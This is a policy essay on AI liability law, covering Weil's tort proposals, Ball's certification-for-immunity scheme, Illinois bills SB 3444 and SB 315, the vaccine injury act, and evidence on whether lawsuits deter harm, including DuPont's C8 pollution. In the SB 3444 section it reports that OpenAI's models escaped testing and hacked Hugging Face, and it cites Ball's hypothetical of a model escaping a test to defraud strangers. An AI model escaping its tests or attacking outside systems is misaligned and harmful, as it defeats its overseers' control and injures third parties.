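Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* responds to van der Merwe and colleagues. Weil agrees that existing tort law cannot deter the largest harms, but he proposes punitive damages in near misses to fix this. He also thinks they expect too much of regulation. He argues that developers who expect to pay for harm will probably follow a safety rule that is clearly worth its cost, even if they aren't required to. He expects an agency's poorer information to make some of the less obvious rules too strict and others too lax.

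Weil also has answers on speed and overconfidence. Legislatures could settle the liability rules before any case arises, and the compulsory insurance he proposes would force an overconfident developer to persuade a more cautious insurer before deploying. He admits that this requirement is partly regulation. An insurer that could stop a release by refusing cover would be doing some of an approval agency's work. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, drawing on the experience of cybersecurity, doubt that insurance can do that work well.

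Weil leaves other gaps for governments to fill. Private companies may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign state. Courts also cannot hold companies liable for some indirect harms. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese labs catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out an unsafe system to stay ahead, nobody injured by OpenAI's system could plausibly sue Meta.

The remaining dispute is mainly about harm larger than a developer's assets. If juries could charge developers for such risks in advance, the company in Ramakrishnan's example would face close to the full cost to everyone, and regulation would lose its biggest advantage. But Weil's scheme could also give developers more reason not to investigate those risks. The best evidence for a multibillion-dollar award would be the developer's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and a developer that never made an estimate would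 be harder to charge.

### Predictions for the mass tort record

If liability can only fill gaps left by regulation, we would expect lawsuits to have made products safer mainly where injuries appeared quickly, victims could identify the manufacturer and the company could pay. Where disease took decades to appear or was hard to trace, we would expect companies to have kept selling the product until a regulator stopped them. Evidence that lawsuits often led companies to fix such products while regulators did nothing would count against this view.

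If liability discourages investigation, we would expect to find that companies avoided studying dangers they suspected, or hid what they found, and did more research when an agency required it. Company files that came out in litigation can be used to test this. Alarming research in a company's files would suggest that fear of lawsuits did not stop it from studying the danger, though it may have stopped it from disclosing the results.

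The record is also a biased sample. It omits regulation's successes, because injuries that rules prevented led to no lawsuits. And many of the largest dockets concern drugs and implants, which the Food and Drug Administration already oversaw, so regulation, like liability, had failed to prevent the alleged harm. The better test is whether companies became more careful after courts made it easier to sue, or only after an agency gained new powers.

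## The case for limiting developers' liability

Sacks, Weil and Ramakrishnan all want to keep the threat of lawsuits over frontier AI. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks one large class of those lawsuits, brought by people harmed when a customer misuses a model, would do more harm than good. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accepts that developers should answer for their own conduct. If a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, he writes, its developer could and probably should face a tort claim.

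### Paying for what other people do

Ball compares AI with the telephone network, electricity and the railways. A power company may owe damages if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but the victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He argues that American law protects such companies because people can use their services for almost anything, and no company could pay for all the harm its customers cause.

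Ball thinks AI makes the problem worse. Negligence covers only foreseeable harms, and that limit works for a railway because it can be misused in relatively few ways. But everything people do involves intelligence. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. He asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone ever does with it.

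The story fits strict liability better than negligence, because under negligence a careful seller would not be liable. Ball objects that negligence would let judges and juries with no expertise in AI decide what was reasonable, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. He also expects negligence to amount to strict liability for developers that publish their models' weights, because they could always have kept better control by not publishing. Ramakrishnan sees this possibility as an advantage of negligence, since it would discourage companies from choosing a method of release because it is hard to trace.

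An AI developer also has more control than a power company over what its customers do. It can train a model to refuse requests and can watch for illicit use, and Ball says frontier developers should do both. He acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. His comparison therefore supports ending lawsuits only if rules replace them.

Ball also doubts that lawsuits reach the right company, because victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had injured someone by using Manus, the easiest company to sue would have been Anthropic, however small its part in the harm. Ball adds that juries award very different sums for similar injuries. By the 1980s this uncertainty had left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even town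 governments struggling to buy insurance. He fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by far more than a month in their competition with China.

If Ball is right, the mass tort record should show useful products disappearing along with harmful ones, and solvent companies paying for harm that others mainly caused. Evidence that courts usually distinguished careful companies from careless ones would count against his argument.

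### Certification in return for protection

Ball proposes that Congress or a state legislature create a commission to license private bodies that write safety standards for AI. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and accept an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over a user's misuse of its models. People could still sue over harm from the developer's own use of a model, and under civil rights and consumer protection statutes. A developer would lose its protection if it broke the standards, or if its conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

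Certifiers that compete for developers have a reason to be lenient. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end protection from liability for every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid the certifier its careless rivals preferred. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and if most of them chose the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

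The scheme is voluntary, so it also depends on developers fearing lawsuits. A company that expects to pay $50 million a year over user misuse would spend up to $50 million a year on extra safety work to be rid of those claims. If Weil is right that existing law would seldom make a developer pay for misuse, few would join to avoid lawsuits. Ball thinks certification would also help developers sell to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries.

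He prefers full protection but offers a weaker version that would cover only smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that threshold, the developer would have no protection, or courts would presume that it had taken reasonable care and let victims prove otherwise. In May 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a bill to create a voluntary pilot programme for independent bodies that assess AI systems, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

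### Illinois SB 3444

State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. The bill reversed Ball's threshold. Victims of smaller harms would keep their ordinary right to sue, and developers would be protected only when the harm was a "critical harm".

The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The definition also required that either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer whose model helped terrorists make a virus could therefore claim protection. If hackers directed a model through a cyberattack,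 the victims could probably still sue its developer under ordinary law, because the model had not acted on its own.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. A developer would lose protection if it caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". Recklessness generally means knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it, so a careless developer would owe nothing. The law professor Anat Lior said this set the bar very low for such a dangerous activity (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

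To qualify, a developer had to publish two documents. The first was a safety protocol, which had to summarise:

- how the developer tested for critical harms and what it might do if a model crossed a danger threshold
- what precautions it took, and whether outsiders checked them
- how it protected unreleased weights from theft
- how it would monitor models after release and decide when one needed new tests

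The second was a transparency report, published with each model, that summarized the test results and any steps taken in response. The developer could black out trade secrets in both. It had to follow its protocol before release, but protection did not depend on following it afterwards. The bill set no minimum standard for the tests and did not require anyone to audit them. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify instead by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The Act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

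SB 3444 also protected developers from claims that Ball would allow. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Ball's scheme would let the victims of such an escape sue. Under SB 3444, if such an escape did $1 billion of property damage, they would have had to prove that the developer was reckless.

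### What became of the bill

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for SB 3444. She warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said state laws could help if they moved the country towards a common federal system, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety plans and made them liable for certain harms to children. Weil told Munis that SB 3444 required very little of developers and gave them "near total protection" in return.

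Cunningham wrote in April that the final version was highly unlikely to include sweeping relief from liability. In May, Niedermeyer told the state senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the liability provision. She said the company had backed the bill as a step towards common national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the provision as an endorsement. Transformer notes that the sponsor had called the bill an OpenAI initiative. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

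OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261, and the governor signed it in July. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the country, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law gives injured people no new way to sue, according to the Legal Examiner. Its "safe harbor" lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, so it doesn't protect them from tort claims. Illinois therefore has compulsory audits somewhat like those Ball proposes, without the liability protection he would give developers in return.

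### The vaccine precedent

The main American precedent for limiting lawsuits to protect a useful product is the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Parents had blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage in their children. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), plaintiffs filed nine suits against the manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine.

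Under the Act, an injured person generally has to bring a claim against the federal government before suing a manufacturer. Officials called special masters decide the claims. If the injury appears in an official table and began within the listed time, they presume that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine was the cause. No claimant has to prove that the vaccine was defective or the manufacturer careless. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, funds the programme. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the money reaches victims, compared with about half in tort cases.

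A claimant can reject the programme's decision and sue. But manufacturers are not liable for unavoidable side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The Court read this rule in *Bruesewitz* as barring every claim that a manufacturer should have designed a vaccine differently.

SB 3444 would have limited suits without creating a fund like the vaccine programme's, which spreads losses across everyone who pays for vaccines. The victims of a careless developer would have borne their own losses. The vaccine fund does not make manufacturers careful, because the tax that finances it is the same on a safe vaccine as on a dangerous one. The Food and Drug Administration, which must license a vaccine before anyone can sell it, is mainly responsible for that. The majority in *Bruesewitz* thought that federal agencies and the fund could together replace lawsuits over vaccine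 design. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that no agency made manufacturers keep improving their designs as science advanced.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the FDA's licence, and a table of injuries would be hard to draw up for a technology with so many uses. Vaccine makers were leaving the market when Congress acted, whereas Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was about to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. Like vaccines, though, AI can benefit people who never pay for it, which is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for rejecting strict liability.

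### What would keep a protected developer careful

Ball argues that liability protection would do little to weaken deterrence of the largest harms. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to put aside such extreme costs. Shavell's model supports him when the harm is far larger than the company's assets. But liability can still deter a company that is able to pay. SB 3444 protected developers from liability for harms of $1 billion or more, and the money Anthropic was about to raise would cover 30 harms of $1 billion.

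The bill's exception for recklessness would have preserved some of this deterrence. If the company that can spend $30 million to halve a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident skipped the precaution, it would pay damages only if the accident happened and victims proved recklessness. Assuming the precaution would protect it from liability, the $30 million would be worth spending if victims had at least a 30% chance of proving recklessness. But recklessness depends on what the company knew, so the bill would have given developers another reason not to look for dangers.

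Ball's scheme deals with this better. A certifier could require both the tests and the precaution, whatever the developer believed about its own risk. A developer that refused would lose its protection against ordinary misuse suits, which would matter even if no catastrophe ever happened. But the certifier would need to know which precautions work, which is Weil's objection to regulators. A lenient certifier could also look as good as a strict one for years, because catastrophes are rare. Removing protection above a threshold would give developers another reason to take care, but it would also make certification less attractive.

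Ball suggests that developers might eventually insure one another against catastrophes with government support, as the nuclear industry does. Weil told Politico, in remarks quoted by PPC Land, that experts know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear disasters, but that nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. He said having the government cover the largest AI risks without such rules would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI would first require developers to carry insurance, to give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are.

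## Do companies take more care when they expect to be sued?

Weil and Sacks both assume that a company takes more care when it expects to pay for accidents. Legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether companies behave this way. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, reviewed the evidence in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (1994). He rejected the strong claim that tort law prevents carelessness as thoroughly as economic models predict, because careless driving, medical errors and dangerous products were far too common for it to be true. He accepted the moderate claim that tort law prevents a significant amount of carelessness, but much less than the models predict. However, his best evidence concerned drivers, doctors and employers rather than manufacturers.

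### Railways and hospitals

In 1908 Congress made it easier for injured railway workers to sue their employers, who could no longer escape liability by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Schwartz cites an estimate by Stole that this change saved as many as 32,000 lives over 72 years. Risk managers at two large railways told Schwartz that their companies began protecting workers' hearing once claims for hearing loss became common. Railways are an easy case for liability because an injured worker knows which company to sue.

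The evidence on hospitals is harder to interpret. A Harvard team examined the records of 31,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 and found that negligence had injured about one in 100. Claim rates varied up to fivefold between regions of the state, so the team could check whether hospitals that faced more claims injured fewer people. It estimated that malpractice liability reduced negligent injuries by about 30%. But the regions may have differed in other ways that affected safety, and one member of the team had earlier called the effect "fairly modest".

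Liability can be worth its cost even when it prevents only a minority of injuries. Schwartz estimated that the malpractice system cost the country about $15 billion in 1984, mostly for extra tests and other precautions that doctors and hospitals took to avoid lawsuits. He valued the injuries it prevented at about $19.5 billion. On these figures, which he called tentative, malpractice law failed to prevent seven in ten negligent injuries, but its benefits still exceeded its costs.

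Between 2003 and 2005, five states weakened the threat of malpractice suits by capping what victims could win for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) compared hospitals in those states with hospitals in states that did not change their law, using a federal agency's indicators of complications that hospitals can often prevent. These complications became more common where states had capped damages. The published paper reports this effect for certain non-fatal events. An earlier version, whose abstract the consumer group Public Citizen reproduced, concluded more broadly that patient safety generally fell.

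Following states before and after a change in the law is better than comparing regions at one moment. But with only five states, anything else that happened to their hospitals in the same years could be mistaken for an effect of the caps. Using hospital discharge records, Frakes and Jena found no sign that care got worse after caps of this kind. In Jotwell, an online law journal, a reviewer of Zabinski and Black's work called the answer to whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive".

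### Manufacturers

The evidence on manufacturers comes mostly from their own reports. In 1983 the RAND Corporation published interviews with nine large manufacturers, and its summary described product liability as a powerful influence on design. Schwartz read the whole study and found that only one of the nine seemed to have made its designs significantly safer because of liability. In a survey of 232 large corporations in the late 1980s, about 32% of risk managers said liability had led their company to make a product's design safer, and 37% said it had led to better labels. Risk managers have a reason to think their work matters, and a new label may only help the company in court. Still, Schwartz thought companies had little reason to make up safety improvements, since business groups at the time were complaining that liability did harm.

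Researchers have had trouble finding these improvements in accident figures. Graham studied American car deaths over 38 years and could not show that product liability had been a major cause of safer driving, although he found that lawsuits had sped up the redesign of some models. Many other things affect road deaths, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

Individual cases point in both directions. In December 1993 a St. Louis jury awarded $78 million, including punitive damages, against Domino's Pizza over a crash involving one of its drivers. Domino's had promised delivery within thirty minutes, which gave drivers a reason to speed. It dropped the promise after the verdict and acknowledged that the verdict had influenced the decision. This is the response Weil hopes for, in which a large award leads a company to remove the source of the danger. But in the early 1980s Eli Lilly promoted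 the arthritis drug Oraflex despite knowing of deaths overseas linked to it, even though product liability was already well developed and the company had plenty of money to lose. Lilly withdrew the drug after fifty Americans had died.

### Small aircraft

Companies can also respond to liability by leaving the market, and customers may change their behaviour too. Economists have studied both responses through American law on small aircraft.

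Under the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, the owner of a small plane generally cannot sue its manufacturer once the plane is 18 years old. The manufacturer designed such a plane long ago, so any sudden change in its safety must come from the people who own and fly it. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that planes became less likely to have an accident once their owners lost the right to sue.

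For the 2008 version of their study, Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes on either side of the age limit before and after the Act, controlling for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. The annual chance of an accident, initially 0.74%, fell by about 11%. Tabarrok gave the published estimate as 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. The economists found no such fall when they tested an imaginary law passed in 1987. Pilots of the exempted planes also flew much less at night and were more likely to file flight plans and wear seat belts.

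This is evidence that pilots have less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss, an effect called moral hazard. The study cannot show whether manufacturers design safer planes when they expect lawsuits, because it compares planes whose designs could no longer change.

Other research suggests that liability made flying more dangerous by making new planes scarce. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and blame those costs for a 90% fall in sales of new planes. Pilots kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. They may attribute too much of the fall in sales to liability, since there were also an oil shock and two recessions in those years. But Cessna and Beech did stop making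 small planes because of liability, and both started again soon after the 1994 Act.

### Products that never reached the market

Ball predicted that the record would show useful products disappearing along with harmful ones, and research on medical devices partly supports him. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sharp rise in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. They compared the affected technologies with others before and after the change and found that innovation in implants fell steeply, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. This hurt the implant makers, who needed the material, and any patients who would have benefited from better implants. In Ball's example of the AI agent Manus, Anthropic is in the suppliers' position, and it too could respond to liability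 risk by refusing to sell to risky customers.

A second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), matched lawsuits with new product launches by leading device companies. After a lawsuit, the defendant introduced fewer new products, and so did other companies that sold the same kind of device. Launches of other kinds of device did not fall, and neither did patenting. The other companies reacted without being sued, which is good evidence that the threat of a lawsuit changes behaviour.

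Neither study shows whether the missing products would have been safe. Liability is supposed to make companies drop dangerous products, and Schwartz gives two examples of how hard it can be to tell whether a product was dangerous. The manufacturer of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, won almost every case that blamed the drug for birth defects, but withdrew it because of the cost of defending the cases. Schwartz thinks this probably harmed the public. Monsanto blamed the legal system when fear of lawsuits led it not to sell a substitute for asbestos insulation, but the Environmental Protection Agency had identified the substitute as a possible cause of cancer.

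The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012) argues that courts find it harder to judge unfamiliar risks than familiar ones. If courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly, companies may hold back new products that are safer than the ones they would replace.

### When customers and regulators already demand safety

The economists Polinsky and Shavell, who had urged courts to set punitive damages by the 1/*q* rule, later argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that product liability is often unwarranted. A company whose products injure its customers is likely to lose sales, and many products also have to meet safety regulations. Lawsuits may therefore add little to the safety of a widely sold product, and the paper cites studies of several such products in support. Lawsuits are also expensive to run. Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for products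 where market pressure and regulation are weak.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), two law professors, replied in the same journal that Polinsky and Shavell had far too little evidence to conclude that lawsuits add nothing to safety. They also thought that the two economists had left out much of what product liability is for. It lets people hold a company to account for wrongfully injuring them, which a health insurance claim does not.

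On safety, the studies of cars and aircraft fit Polinsky and Shavell's argument but do not prove it, because Graham's method could have missed a modest effect and Helland and Tabarrok did not study manufacturers' care. The argument is also about customers, who can stop buying a dangerous product. Pilots choose which plane to buy, and drivers read about recalls, but someone who lives near a factory is not its customer and cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. The factory's customers may never learn about the neighbours' illnesses, or may not care enough to give up products that are cheap and work well. Research on company reputations, which Shapira and Zingales summarise in their article on DuPont, suggests that companies lose much less when they harm outsiders than when they cheat their customers or investors.

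Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning therefore supports liability for harm to bystanders, unless regulators already prevent that harm. The moral hazard that Helland and Tabarrok found is also much less of a concern with bystanders, who often do not know they are at risk and could do little about it if they did. Many victims of the AI catastrophes that worry Weil would be bystanders. For example, a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may never have used the model that the attackers used. Goldberg and Zipursky's point about holding wrongdoers to account also applies to these victims, but it is no reason to think that the threat of a lawsuit would have prevented the harm.

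### What DuPont knew about C8

DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make the non-stick coating Teflon. Between 1951 and 2003, its Washington Works plant in West Virginia released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, from which it seeped into drinking water. This pollution didn't harm Teflon's buyers, but the plant's neighbours drank the chemical for decades without knowing it existed.

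Lawsuits eventually forced DuPont to hand over its files. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of these documents to reconstruct a decision the company made in May 1984. They chose DuPont partly because theories of deterrence predict that a rich, long-established company with a good reputation would behave well.

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 the company's doctor noticed raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and a year later its laboratory reported that the chemical killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that C8 does not break down and builds up in the human body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont monitored seven pregnant workers and found C8 in umbilical cord blood. Two of the seven babies had eye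 and nostril defects. The company moved women of childbearing age out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours.

In 1984 DuPont sent employees to collect tap water near the plant, some of it from their own homes, and found C8 in the samples. Nine business unit heads then met with the chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff. The company could stop using C8, keep using it and install equipment to reduce the pollution, or carry on as before. The business heads understood that the medical and legal departments wanted the company to stop using C8, but they made no change, and production more than doubled.

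Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the executives set out to harm anyone. The memo of the meeting described a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", but it left out important facts known elsewhere in the company. Nobody in 1984 knew how many people would fall ill, and the company did not try to find out. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An in-house lawyer held workshops on what employees should avoid putting in writing. This is strong evidence that fear of lawsuits can discourage investigation, as Ramakrishnan expects it will in AI.

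### The price of an incinerator

The 1984 memo estimated that an incinerator to destroy the waste would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales estimate the total cost at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars, which is about the cost of building the incinerator and running it indefinitely, discounted at a real interest rate of 5.6%.

The harm from DuPont's C8 pollution was an estimated $369 million or more in 1984 money. The estimate covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and the six diseases that an independent panel of scientists later linked to C8. It includes 21 extra cases of kidney cancer a year. It leaves out damage to the environment and any illness after 2013, when DuPont stopped using the chemical. Even so, the estimated harm was about twenty times the price of the incinerator.

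DuPont cared instead about how the cost of the incinerator compared with what it expected to pay if caught. Shapira and Zingales assume that the executives foresaw every payment through 2017, which favors the theory of deterrence. They then calculate the 1984 value of those payments using the 9.8% interest rate on government debt at the time. The last column here applies that rate to each payment.

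| Year | What DuPont paid for | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Class action over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | About $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Federal penalty for withholding information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 injury suits | $670 million | $31 million |

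DuPont also settled with a family of farmers for an undisclosed sum. The payments in the table come to more than $1.1 billion, but discounted to 1984 they were worth only about $100 million. The incinerator would have cost $18.8 million, so a company interested only in its shareholders' money would have gained by building it only if the chance of having to pay was above about 19%.

### How likely was DuPont to pay?

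No document records what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19%, because DuPont paid as much as it did only after four unlikely events:

- The farmers, whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, found through a family connection a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew how to read their files.
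- DuPont's own lawyer had discussed the problem candidly in emails, at a time when few people realised that company servers kept them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a dangerous substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Most states still do not allow this.
- Bilott's team spent $70 million from the settlement on a health study, paying residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, instead of sharing the money out. The results linked C8 to disease and made the injury suits possible.

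If each of these had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. That figure exaggerates how safe DuPont was from liability. Listing the steps that led to any event makes it look improbable, because the list leaves out the other ways it could have happened. A different lawyer or a whistleblower might have exposed the company, and it might have paid something even without the health study. Better evidence comes from a federal amnesty in 1991, which let chemical companies report risks late without the full penalty. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. Companies had evidently been withholding many reports without being caught.

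The 19% depends on some debatable choices. Half of the $100 million is the health study and medical monitoring, counted as if DuPont had paid their full value in 2005. Without those costs, the incinerator would have made sense only if DuPont had at least a 39% chance of paying. An incinerator would also have done nothing about the C8 released before 1984, so it would have saved DuPont less than the full $100 million. That raises the threshold further. Lawsuits after 2017 lower it slightly. Another $1 billion paid in 2024 would have been worth only about $24 million in 1984, enough to lower the threshold from 19% to about 15%. Including damage to DuPont's reputation would also lower it.

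It is also unclear how much the executives thought they might have to pay. Shapira and Zingales rely on an internal description of C8 as the company's "number one legal issue", but they date the description to the 1980s in one place and to the early 1990s in another, so it may not show what anyone expected in 1984.

None of this changes the main finding, because the incinerator was cheap. If it had prevented all the harm that Shapira and Zingales count, installing it would have been financially worthwhile for DuPont once the company expected to pay for about 5% of that harm. With a 10% chance of paying $100 million, it expected to pay for less than 3%. The DuPont case therefore does not refute Weil's theory that companies take more care when they expect to pay more. It is a bad example for Sacks, because ordinary tort law applied throughout and the company still released the chemical for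 another 29 years.

The executives had even less reason to worry than the shareholders. By 2003, when newspapers began paying serious attention to C8, 19 of the 29 people who had sat on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched press coverage up to 2015 for the managers named in the documents and found that reporters had mentioned only one of them, the former chief medical officer, in connection with C8. DuPont later spun off the business as Chemours.

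Regulation also failed. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it left chemicals already on the market largely alone unless the Environmental Protection Agency had evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of the evidence. After lawsuits brought out the documents, Bilott sent them to the agency, which then acted against DuPont. Schwartz had noted this use of litigation in 1994. A lawsuit can prompt a regulator to act by uncovering information the regulator lacked, even when it comes too late to deter the company being sued.

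### Frequent accidents and rare disasters

Nearly all the measurable effects in these studies come from frequent accidents. A hospital that leaves instruments inside patients can expect to be sued soon afterwards, and the patients usually know where they had the operation. In such cases the evidence favours Schwartz's moderate claim, though his figures suggest that most negligent injuries happen despite the threat of a lawsuit.

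Disasters are too rare for researchers to measure the effect of liability by counting accidents. In one check, Helland and Tabarrok compared only planes aged 17 and 19, and found about 15% fewer accidents among the older ones. They could not rule out chance, even though small planes were having well over a thousand accidents a year. Suppose that liability halved the risk of an industrial catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% a year. Over a century, researchers would expect one catastrophe without liability and half of one with it, which is too small a difference to detect.

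In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Schwartz's review cites Ashford and Stone's finding that American chemical companies then dramatically improved how they stored hazardous materials, partly because they feared "massive tort liability". New rules also required companies to report what they stored at each site, and publishing that information made them more aware of how much they could be sued for. This is the best evidence in the review that liability can make companies guard against a disaster they have not yet had. But the companies acted only after a disaster elsewhere had shown them what could happen, and nobody can separate the effect of the lawsuits they feared from the effect of the new rules.

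In the late 1980s, the Conference Board, a business research group, asked 2,000 chief executives how their companies had responded to lawsuits they had experienced and to lawsuits they anticipated. About 270 replied. Of these, 35% reported making products safer because of lawsuits they had experienced, and 19% because of lawsuits they anticipated. For redesigning products, the figures were 33% and 13%. With so few replies, the percentages may not describe companies in general. But the gap suggests that many companies wait for a lawsuit before they change anything, which is too late if the first lawsuit follows a catastrophe.

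## Do payments match the harm, and do they come in time?

DuPont paid for only part of the harm from its C8 pollution, and did so decades late. The table below compares five larger mass torts. Vioxx was a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, when a clinical trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Roundup is a weedkiller made by Monsanto, which the German company Bayer bought in 2018. The last row, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, is included for contrast because it was a sudden accident that everyone could see, and BP could afford to pay for it.

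| Case | Estimated harm | Paid or promised | Years from first known internal warning to main payment | What the company was worth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | About 430,000 cancer deaths, 1965–2029 | $70 billion by 2002, and more since | 53 (1935 to 1988) | Manville went bankrupt in 1982; Berkshire Hathaway bought it for about $1.9 billion in 2001 |
| Tobacco | About 480,000 deaths a year | $246 billion over 25 years | 45 (1953 to 1998) | Philip Morris: about $130 billion at the end of 1998 |
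| Vioxx | 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease | $4.85 billion to users, $950 million to governments | 7 (2000 to 2007) | Merck: about $120 billion in late 2007 |
| Opioids | Over 900,000 overdose deaths since 1999, about 300,000 of them involving prescription opioids | $58.6 billion | About 24 (late 1990s to 2021) | Purdue dissolved in 2026; McKesson, a distributor, was worth about $30 billion in 2021 |
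| Roundup | Disputed; most regulators think it does not cause cancer | Up to $23 billion | 21 (1999 to 2020), if a consultant's 1999 report counts as a warning | Bayer: about €90 billion in 2018, about €20 billion in early 2025 |
| Deepwater Horizon | 11 deaths and the largest marine oil spill in American history | About $65 billion | Two months after the accident | BP: about $135 billion at the end of 2010 |

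The tobacco total includes at least $206 billion that the largest cigarette companies promised 46 states over 25 years in the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, mainly to repay the cost of treating sick smokers. It also includes about $40 billion from earlier settlements with the other four states. The opioid total comes from the *Global Settlement Tracker* (2026) and includes a $774 million deal with the grocery chain Albertsons that was not yet final in April. For Roundup, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports a settlement of up to $7.25 billion on top of the $16 billion that Bayer had already set aside.

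### How large the gap is

The estimate of asbestos deaths comes from a 1982 projection by Nicholson and colleagues, which lawyers still treated as the standard reference when RAND studied the litigation in 2005. Other researchers disagreed with it at the time. For 1985 to 2009, Nicholson expected 228,795 cancer deaths, while a study paid for by the manufacturer Johns-Manville expected about 40,000 cases. RAND checked Nicholson's figures for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, against later cancer registry data and found them close. Nobody could run the same check on lung cancer because it has many other causes.

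More recent estimates are higher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) linked asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year, while Nicholson's projection implies about 3,000 a year for the early 2020s. *Assessing trends and burden of occupational exposure to asbestos* found that deaths from workplace exposure rose between 1990 and 2019, though Nicholson had expected them to peak in the 1990s.

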